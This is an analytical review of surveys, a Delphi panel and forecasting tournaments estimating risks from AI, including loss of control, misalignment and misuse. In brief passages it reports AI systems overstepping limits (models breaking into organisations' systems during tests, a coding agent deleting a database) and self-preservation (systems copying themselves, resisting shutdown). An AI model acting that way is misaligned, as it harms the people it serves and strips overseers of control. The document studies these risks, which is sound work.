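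Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, and 87% of respondents answered at least 10%. Answers clustered towards the two ends, and the middle half ranged from 15% to 75%.

The Institute for Security and Technology's web summary of *AI and the Future of National Security* gives this result as 33% of respondents *expecting* AI to escape human control, but the full report makes clear that 33% is the median probability. At least a quarter of respondents answered 75% or higher, and fewer than half can have answered above 50%, so between a quarter and a half thought loss of control more likely than not. The share may be a third, but the published median doesn't show that.

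The same people gave much lower probabilities for mass death. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 26% put the chance at 10% or higher. Most respondents chose a probability below 1% for extinction caused by AI within 50 years.

Many respondents think AI may well escape human control in the next decade, and most think it almost certainly won't kill everyone in the next five years. These views are consistent if losing control can be fairly undramatic. A modest AI program that copied itself between computers and that nobody could fully remove would be outside human control without threatening civilisation. Several respondents described a slower process, in which people lose their skills and stop noticing what they have delegated. An expert's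 33% for loss of control therefore shouldn't be quoted as a 33% chance of disaster.

Only 56 of the survey's 111 respondents gave usable answers about both the chance of an AI catastrophe and the highest chance they thought society should accept. Of those 56, 61% (about 34 people) put the chance of catastrophe at or above the highest acceptable level. The report's foreword wrongly calls them "a majority of respondents". Many other respondents said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level, which is a reasonable answer to a very difficult question.

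The survey closed on 15 July, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, so those disclosures can't explain the high figures for loss of control. Respondents might well give higher figures now.

### Effects of the sample and the wording

Estimates can vary greatly depending on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard University event almost the same extinction question that AI researchers had answered in 2023. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the researchers. Some of the gap may come from small changes in wording, from having the audience choose a range instead of giving a number, and from more than two years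 of progress in AI. The largest factor is probably that the audience was not a random sample, since its members had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction.

The safety leaders' 25% and the AI researchers' 10% probably differ for the same reason. The leaders' question had a deadline of 2100, which should lower their answer, but it also covered causes other than AI, which should raise it, so the net effect of the wording is unclear. The leaders also answered 14 months later. These differences don't seem enough to explain why their figure is two and a half times as high.

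Low response rates can bias a survey in a less visible way, because people's views may affect whether they reply. In the December 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, but about nine in ten of the people contacted never replied. If only 30% of the non-respondents would have given such a high answer, the true share would be about 32%. Grace and colleagues checked for response bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This makes bias from factors like seniority less likely, but worried researchers could still have been more likely to reply than unworried ones in the same group. The bias might also run the other way, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

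The best evidence about wording comes from asking the same population two versions of a question. In 2023, participants gave extremely bad outcomes a mean of 9% when they had to divide 100% among five possibilities. When asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, they gave a mean of 16.2%. The first figure should have been higher, because that question assumed very powerful AI and included any extremely bad outcome. The median was 5% both times, so the wording seems to have mainly affected people who gave high answers.

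Wording had an even stronger effect on dates. Participants gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every *task* by 2047, but of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, and Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap of nearly 70 years.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the extinction question and describes the view that speculative disasters distract from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the methods are. The critics have a point about the mean estimates, given the jump from 9% to 16.2%. But the median was 5% even when extinction was only an example attached to one of five outcomes, so the framing can't have created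 the concern by itself. The survey also found widespread concern about bias and inequality.

Similar numbers can also be misleading. In the 2023 survey, 73% of AI researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups, and in 2026, 72% of national-security professionals ranked adversarial misuse among their top three threats. The researchers could express that level of concern about all 11 scenarios, whereas the national-security professionals could choose only three threats. The second result is therefore stronger evidence that respondents put misuse ahead of other dangers. The two groups may also have imagined different culprits, such as a terrorist cell for the researchers and the Chinese government for the national-security professionals.

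The contrast over extinction is harder to explain. About half of the AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment, while most of the national-security professionals put extinction below 1%. AI researchers may be more pessimistic because they know the technology better, or national-security professionals may be less pessimistic because they have seen how hard it is to kill very large numbers of people. But the questions also differed. The AI researchers' answers could include futures in which everyone survives but humanity has lost its power, and the general question set no deadline. The national-security professionals considered only the next 50 years and chose from ranges that included very small probabilities, which may have made small answers feel more normal. Measuring how much of the gap is real disagreement would require asking both groups the same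 question.

The table below gives the main results. Some percentages in the last column are probabilities and others are shares of respondents, so each one needs to be read with its question.

| Survey | Population | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | 75 AI safety and governance researchers (56% response) | Cause of an existential catastrophe, assuming that AI led to one | Median of 10–12.5% each for misuse and war; 50% for three AI-driven scenarios together |
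| Kilian and colleagues, 2022 | 79 respondents on likelihood, 42 on impact | Ratings out of 100 | Likelihood: misuse 62, failures 74, influence-seeking AI 65. Impact: 71, 68, 84 |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | Concern over the next thirty years; probability of outcomes as bad as extinction | 73% substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups; 38–51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction |
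| AI Impacts, December 2024, as reported by Portfolio | 1,580 published AI researchers (10% response) | Probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 10%; 51% gave at least 10% |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |
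| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, April–July 2026 | 111 US national-security professionals (350 invitations) | Top three threats; AI outside human control within ten years; AI catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050 | 72% included misuse; median probability of 33% for loss of control; 40% gave at least 5% to the catastrophe |

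## The Delphi panel of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, researchers put the same questions to the same people several times and, between rounds, show everyone the group's anonymous answers and reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 people in 37 countries, and published the results in June 2026. They asked about 24 risks, including deliberate attacks and misaligned systems, on the same scale.

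### Recruitment and questions

Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive publications on AI risk or governance. The research team emailed people from its own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks and let people nominate themselves. It could track responses only for the database and the suggested colleagues. In those two groups, 163 of 826 people (20%) took part. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and only nine people said they worked at a leading AI company. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

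The 24 risks came from an MIT catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They include biased decisions, environmental damage and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Panellists rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Specialists in discrimination therefore didn't have to guess about malware, but different groups rated different risks, and people may overestimate the danger they have chosen to study.

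For each risk, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Putting 20 points on "catastrophic" meant giving it a 20% chance. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable in one of eight other areas, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Neither the risks nor the scale depended on anyone building AGI.

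Panellists did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, and panellists interpreted it differently. One expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress, while another assumed the measures would address safety but not competition between companies.

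In later rounds, panellists saw charts of the group's answers, other people's comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. Their previous answers were already filled in, and they could change them. The supplement shows feedback on severity only from the third round, so panellists may have had just one chance to revise those estimates after seeing everyone else's.

Panellists sometimes debated each other in the comments. A summary on misalignment quoted a sceptic who thought AI systems only reflect human values and have no goals of their own. Another panellist replied that a system doesn't need humanlike goals to cause harm, and gave the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while carrying out a task for its user.

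### The chance of a catastrophe by 2030

The table gives the panel's average probabilities for the five risks with the highest overall severity, and for misalignment.

| Risk | People claiming expertise | Business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
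| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | in a chart only | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Saeri and colleagues write that mitigations lower the figure for misalignment by 8 percentage points to 9%, so the figure without mitigations is 17%. They report confidence intervals only for the five most severe risks.

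The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the panel's answers. They show how much an average might change with a different set of similar experts, but not how wrong the experts might be as a group. They are wide enough that the order of the risks means little. The overall severity scores are even closer together, with dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all at 3.49 out of 5.

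The averages also hide disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report that panellists differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe is. One put the chance of a catastrophe from governance failure at 40%, while the panel's average was about 14%.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, every estimate was lower, but none fell below 5%. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, to 7%, while the estimate for power centralisation fell by about two-fifths. Panellists may have thought competition was easier to deal with. But the scenario assumes that companies and governments try to reduce the risks, and competition is one of the main reasons they might not, so the 7% applies to a world in which part of the problem is already solved.

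### Misuse and misalignment in the same category

"Weapons and cyberattacks" is a misuse category, because it requires people to use AI as a weapon. "Dangerous capabilities" covers both misuse and loss of control. It includes systems that can deceive people, design weapons, break into computers or copy themselves, and it counts harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and accidents. An expert who feared only terrorists could have given this category the same 20% as one who feared only runaway AI. The panel's similar estimates for the two categories therefore don't show that it thought misuse and loss of control were about equally likely to cause a catastrophe.

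Panellists' comments show how the categories overlap. One gave AI-assisted drones in the war in Ukraine as an example of harm from dangerous capabilities, although soldiers use those drones on purpose. Another, commenting on misalignment, expected misaligned systems to be capable of sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. But they write in the supplement that they chose this list partly because its designers meant the categories to be mutually exclusive.

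Comparing weapons and cyberattacks with misalignment is fairer. The figure for misuse is slightly higher, at 21% against about 17% under business as usual and 12% against 9% with mitigations. But 17% is well inside the confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, and a different group of experts rated each risk.

The categories for deliberate attacks and misalignment don't cover all of misuse and loss of control, respectively. Mass surveillance and fraud fall under other misuse categories. The list also has separate entries for people gradually handing decisions to AI and for groups of AI systems interacting in unplanned ways, both of which could end in loss of control. Misalignment, however, includes failures in which nobody loses control for long. One panellist expected many narrow systems to cause economic and social damage by pursuing goals such as profit or user engagement too single-mindedly.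 The panel's figures are therefore weak evidence that specialists consider deliberate attacks somewhat more likely than misalignment to cause a catastrophe by 2030, and they don't include a probability for loss of control.

### The vote on top concerns

In a separate question, all 272 panellists, whatever their expertise, could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, or about 73 people. Power centralisation followed with 23.5%, then disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%.

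*How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, puts misalignment at 18%. That figure may be unreliable, because the article wrongly reports that fraud won the vote.

If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of the panel. About twice that share chose the weapons and cyberattacks risk, but nearly three-quarters of the panel did not. The result also depends on how many entries the list gives each danger. Someone worried about losing control could choose misalignment, dangerous capabilities, loss of human agency or the interactions between AI systems. One panellist used all three choices on such risks, picking misalignment, loss of agency and a future in which millions of AI agents become too important to switch off. If the list had a single entry for loss of control, a different risk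 might have come first.

Weapons and power centralisation ranked near the top in both the vote and the severity scores. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity score but wasn't among the five most common concerns, perhaps because many people see a race as a cause of other harms and chose those instead. Overreliance on AI ranked higher in the vote (eighth) than for severity (20th). The vote included people from outside each specialism, and voters could weigh harms that are hard to express in deaths or dollars.

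### What counts as a catastrophe

A million deaths and a $100 billion loss are very different events, but both count as catastrophic on this scale. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the loss would reach the threshold even if society as a whole was flourishing. At the other extreme, Saeri and colleagues suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. So a 21% chance of catastrophe shouldn't be read as the chance of a million deaths, still less of extinction. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities, partly because they asked about much larger death tolls.

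The financial threshold caused other problems. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion after a pilot test because some existing harms already cost more than that each year. This left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level of their own. At least one panellist still seems to have had a lower threshold in mind, calling $20 billion a year catastrophic in comments on cyberattacks and fraud and arguing that the damage already exceeds it. Anyone who used that figure would have rated a catastrophe from cyberattacks very likely. A panellist rating a different risk asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. The same question applies to cybercrime, which was expensive long before anyone used AI for it.

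As with the stolen model, one disaster can belong to several categories. A cyberattack using a model that a company had rushed to release could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The probabilities therefore can't be added, and the six in the table would come to more than 100%.

Multiplying doesn't work either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be

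1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If all 18 described the same disaster, the chance would be 10%. The panel's answers don't show where the actual chance falls between these extremes, and Saeri and colleagues warn that they never asked the experts for the probability of at least one catastrophe.

The researchers also describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not measured frequencies. They chose specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and there are no past catastrophes to check the estimates against for dangers such as misalignment. Even so, they argue that many risk-management frameworks, including American dam-safety guidelines, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That argument holds only if the panel's beliefs are at least roughly accurate.

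### Whether the rounds produced agreement

MIT Sloan describes the aim of the Delphi process as clearer areas of agreement and disagreement. The results fit this more cautious description better than the common one, which Saeri and colleagues also give, that the method builds consensus.

Saeri and colleagues tested for consensus only on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. Panellists rated both on five-point scales. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median, and a minimum share to fall exactly on it. That share is more than 60% in the methods section but more than 50% in the supplement, and the chart captions mention only the 90% condition.

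The panel reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median vulnerability rating was "extremely vulnerable", and in 14% of cases where it was "moderately vulnerable". How strong the agreement is depends on which version of the consensus rule produced these figures. If the median is 5, at least half the answers must be 5s, so a requirement that half the answers match the median is met almost automatically. The 90% condition is harder to meet at the top of the scale, where only 4s and 5s count, than in the middle, where 2s, 3s and 4s all do, so the 81% shows strong agreement if it comes from that condition alone.

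The study ran no such test on the probabilities of catastrophe, because each panellist spread 100 points over several levels instead of giving one rating. Saeri and colleagues report more disagreement about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation than about risks with clear precedents, such as cybercrime, and "dispersion rather than consensus" in the vote on top concerns. The panel agreed fairly well on who would suffer and who should act, but much less on the questions that divide people who fear misuse from people who fear loss of control.

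Even where the panel agreed, the rounds may not have produced the agreement. Showing that they did would require comparing the spread of answers in the first and last rounds, and the paper doesn't report how far answers moved. Some panellists changed their minds, and one raised a rating for schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable after reading other people's comments. Another kept theirs, writing "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". A person who moves towards the group may have learned something or may dislike being the odd one out. Anonymity stops people from deferring to a famous professor, but they can still see what the majority thinks. The 58 people who didn't finish all three rounds could also have affected the final spread, especially if dissenters were more likely to leave.

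The rounds are probably more useful for showing why people disagree. One panellist rated governments as only minimally responsible for AI-enabled fraud, arguing that a judge isn't responsible for the crimes that come to court. Others rated governments as highly responsible because they expect governments to protect the public. These panellists may have agreed on the facts, but a single round of ratings wouldn't have revealed that. Morgan's approach of questioning experts separately protects unusual opinions better, but it gives the experts less chance to notice that they have read a question differently.

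### What the panel implies about the routes

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask whether an open-source project, a military or a company would be the most dangerous developer. Their list of actors has one entry for all developers of general-purpose AI, whoever owns them, and the armed forces appear only as part of a sector that AI might harm. The weapons and cyberattacks category doesn't separate these developers either, because it combines governments' autonomous weapons programmes with individuals' misuse of ordinary AI tools.

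Competitive dynamics and power centralisation are most relevant to the question. The definition of competitive dynamics covers a race between "AI developers or state-like actors", so the 16.6% is a reason to worry about races between companies and between governments, but it doesn't separate the two. Power centralisation concerns whoever owns or has access to the most powerful systems, which could be a company or a state.

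The panel's figures give little support to either side of the debate over open release. Supporters could cite the 18% for power centralisation and opponents the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, but with mitigations the figures are nearly equal, at 11% and 12%. Power centralisation is also a broader category than one group seizing control, because it includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. One panellist explained a rating by describing large AI companies driving new competitors out of business.

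A few comments mention particular routes. One panellist worried that open models were spreading faster than testing and regulation could keep up. The panellist who gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe described governments secretly developing autonomous weapons. Another imagined the three largest AI companies selling data to a government that used it for surveillance, which combines the commercial and state routes. Saeri and colleagues chose these excerpts to illustrate different lines of reasoning, so the selection doesn't show how many panellists shared each view.

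The panel gave developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors, such as governments and regulators, the most responsibility for addressing nearly every risk. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website for the project, concludes from this that voluntary action by developers isn't enough and that AI needs enforceable rules. That is an argument for regulating developers, and it doesn't imply that a state should build AGI itself. A panellist could give governments the highest responsibility rating because they can stop a dangerous project, but distrust a government project because nobody else could stop it.

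## Forecasting tournaments and studies of why experts disagree

The Delphi panel disagreed most about risks without clear precedents, such as misalignment, and its design can't show whether more argument would have reduced the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested this more directly by bringing AI specialists and skilled forecasters together for months, paying them to persuade each other and recording how much they changed their minds.

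### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other threats to humanity. The others were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on political and economic questions that would be settled within two years. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and each team wrote up its main arguments.

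Accurate forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward because nobody will know the answers until then. The institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what other specialists and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. Participants could also win prizes for good written explanations.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that AI specialists gave a median 12% chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median was 2.13%. For extinction, which included a fall in population to below 5,000, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The question was whether AI would "cause" extinction, which could include a terrorist using AI as well as a system out of control. But many of the teams' arguments were about the system's own behaviour, such as whether it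 would attack people to stop them switching it off.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some commenters on the announcement blamed the format. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had basically forgotten the subject. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the specialists who stayed may have been unusually committed to the topic. About 42% of specialists and 9% of superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat.

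Disagreement about when AGI would arrive doesn't seem to fully explain why the two groups differed on extinction risk. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or something equally transformative. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, and the AI specialists' was 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, a much smaller relative gap.

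Hadshar presents these as figures for extinction by AI and notes that the superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI. But the follow-up question, as quoted, was about human extinction and did not name a cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1%, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

Participants with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's opinions, tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among AI specialists, the top fifth, only five people, had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction. This would favour the sceptics if people who are good at predicting others' opinions are also good at predicting the future, but nobody knows whether they are over such long periods. The superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly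 small social group who often discuss forecasts together, and they were no better than the specialists at predicting what specialists would say.

The format of a question can affect the answers more than any of this. In the institute's separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million, according to a reader of the announcement. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect surprised the team, but thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible. That is plausible for people who work with probabilities, though even a much smaller effect could exceed the gap between the two groups.

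### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had done so by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of language models, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the specialists.

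The four results are weaker evidence that the specialists are also right about extinction than four independent results would be, because rapid improvement in language models would push all of them up together. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that nothing would change.

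The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the results don't show whose forecasts of extinction to trust. But they suggest that anyone who felt safe mainly because they thought AI was progressing slowly should now feel less safe.

Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of more than 300 specialists in computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters. The first three sets of questions covered AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption, which bear only indirectly on the risk of extinction. Experts gave a 32% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press. This forecast is about the size of the change, whether or not people would welcome it.

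On average, the panel's experts predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and corrected it after readers objected. The two claims differ because an expert could be certain that 23% of colleagues would choose that scenario and also certain that those colleagues would be wrong.

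In June 2026 the institute reported the panel's views on AGI, defined as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Since the superforecasters on this panel don't expect AGI later than the experts do, timing is an even less likely explanation for the two groups' disagreement about extinction in the tournament. The comparison is imperfect because the panel and the tournament had different participants.

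### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

Some readers of the tournament results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI. The institute tested this in a smaller study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants spent eight weeks on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year.

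The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to answer above 10%. Many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Recruitment therefore produced the initial gap between the groups, so the useful result is how much of that gap remained.

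Participants debated on an online forum and had a video call with a member of the other camp every two weeks, usually with a moderator. On these calls, each had to summarise the other's view before looking for cruxes. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that didn't meet the study's definition of catastrophe.

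Small changes in belief are common in studies of this kind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed and 24% that they hadn't. Most of the others said it was complicated. Those scholars could run experiments together, but no experiment can test a forecast about 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding wasn't the main reason the two sides disagreed, because each could summarise the other's best arguments. Sceptics said extinction by 2100 would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everybody is very hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group pointed to rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on developers to be careless.

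A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out one of the concerned group's own arguments, that *survival* would require many things to go right. This may be close to the centre of the dispute, because an estimate of the risk can depend mostly on whether it starts from what must go wrong for a catastrophe or what must go right for survival. Two invented sets of assumptions, both of which sound quite moderate, illustrate the difference. If catastrophe requires six independent things to go wrong, each with a probability of 50%, its chance is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If survival instead requires six independent safeguards to hold, each with a probability of 90%, the chance that they all hold is about 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

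The camps chose different starting points for reasons that go beyond AI. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary defended this group, arguing that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, which takes a long argument. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade proven forecasters strongly suggested that the concerned group's argument was too weak. That reply is less convincing because those forecasters have no record on questions like this.

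### Which cruxes concern which danger

For this study, a good crux was a question, usually with an answer by 2030, that participants expected to change their estimates a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic who puts the catastrophe at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some warning sign. If the sign appears, the estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The weighted average is still 1%:

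0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

A person's current estimate of the risk should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, because someone who expects to become more worried on average should be more worried now. For the same reason, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% would be inconsistent to see more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants' answers implied that settling this would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of only about 5%. Finding such a system would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations, and not finding one would reassure the concerned group.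 The incidents of 2025 and 2026 are relevant to this question.

The table sorts the main disagreements by the kind of danger they concern.

| Question | Who it mattered to | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Will tests show that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown? | Both camps | Loss of control |
| Will alignment research succeed? | Mainly the concerned | Loss of control |
| Will AI harmfully seek power? | Mainly the sceptics | Loss of control |
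| Will new lethal technologies appear? | Mainly the sceptics | Misuse, or weapons for a system that has escaped |
| When will AI far surpass people? | A long-term disagreement | Timing |
| Would killing everyone still be hard for an advanced AI? | A long-term disagreement | Severity, whoever directs the AI |
| Will society respond well enough? | A long-term disagreement | Misuse and loss of control |

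Loss of control dominates the list, unsurprisingly, since half the participants were there because they feared AI catastrophe and many of them worked on AI safety. The study's definition also excluded most misuse. A terrorist attack that killed a billion people would have counted only if civilisation then failed to recover for a million years. The list is a good guide to why people disagree about extinction, but not to whether misuse or loss of control will do more harm.

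Timing mattered more to this disagreement than the tournament figures suggest, though the two groups broadly agreed about AGI itself. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics expected a long period in which AI could do most intellectual work but still lacked physical capabilities and struggled with some awkward remaining tasks.

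The camps nearly agree about the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, of at least one of several very bad outcomes: extinction, a halving of the population through misaligned AI, or very low human well-being because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The camps' forecasts are close partly because the period is longer and partly because the list covers much more than the original question did.

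The two groups also disagreed widely when the question included catastrophes that many people would survive. The sceptics put a 1% chance on AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the concerned group put it at 32%.

Another informative crux for each camp was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence. People may also follow their friends, in which case the number of experts who hold a view is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because they didn't all reach it independently.

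### A tool or an agent

The institute's studies recruited people who were willing to argue about extinction for weeks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) instead used a short questionnaire to reach AI researchers who might never have considered extinction risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied, about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Only about ten worked on AI safety, most of them from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. The questionnaire defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

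Field found that answers clustered around two viewpoints. People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that behaved badly, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who saw it as an *uncontrollable agent* expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

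The tool and agent viewpoints fit the dangers of misuse and loss of control fairly well, because a tool does harm when somebody uses it badly, while an agent may do harm whatever its owner wants. One respondent who was worried about misuse wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". But these viewpoints are tendencies, and respondents don't form two separate groups. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were overstated. Unless many people skipped one of the statements, at least a fifth agreed with both.

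Respondents also rated how well they knew technical terms, including "instrumental convergence" (the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on) and "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves). Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

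In Field's results section, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard of it but knew no more. The abstract describes the 21% as the only respondents who had heard of the concept, which is a much lower standard.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. Experts who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with knowledge of the concept accounting for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

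It also doesn't show who is right. Learning about instrumental convergence may make people worried, but worried people are also more likely to read about it. Someone who joins a safety fellowship will pick up both the vocabulary and the concern from the same colleagues. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could equally say that their concern comes from not understanding how the systems work.

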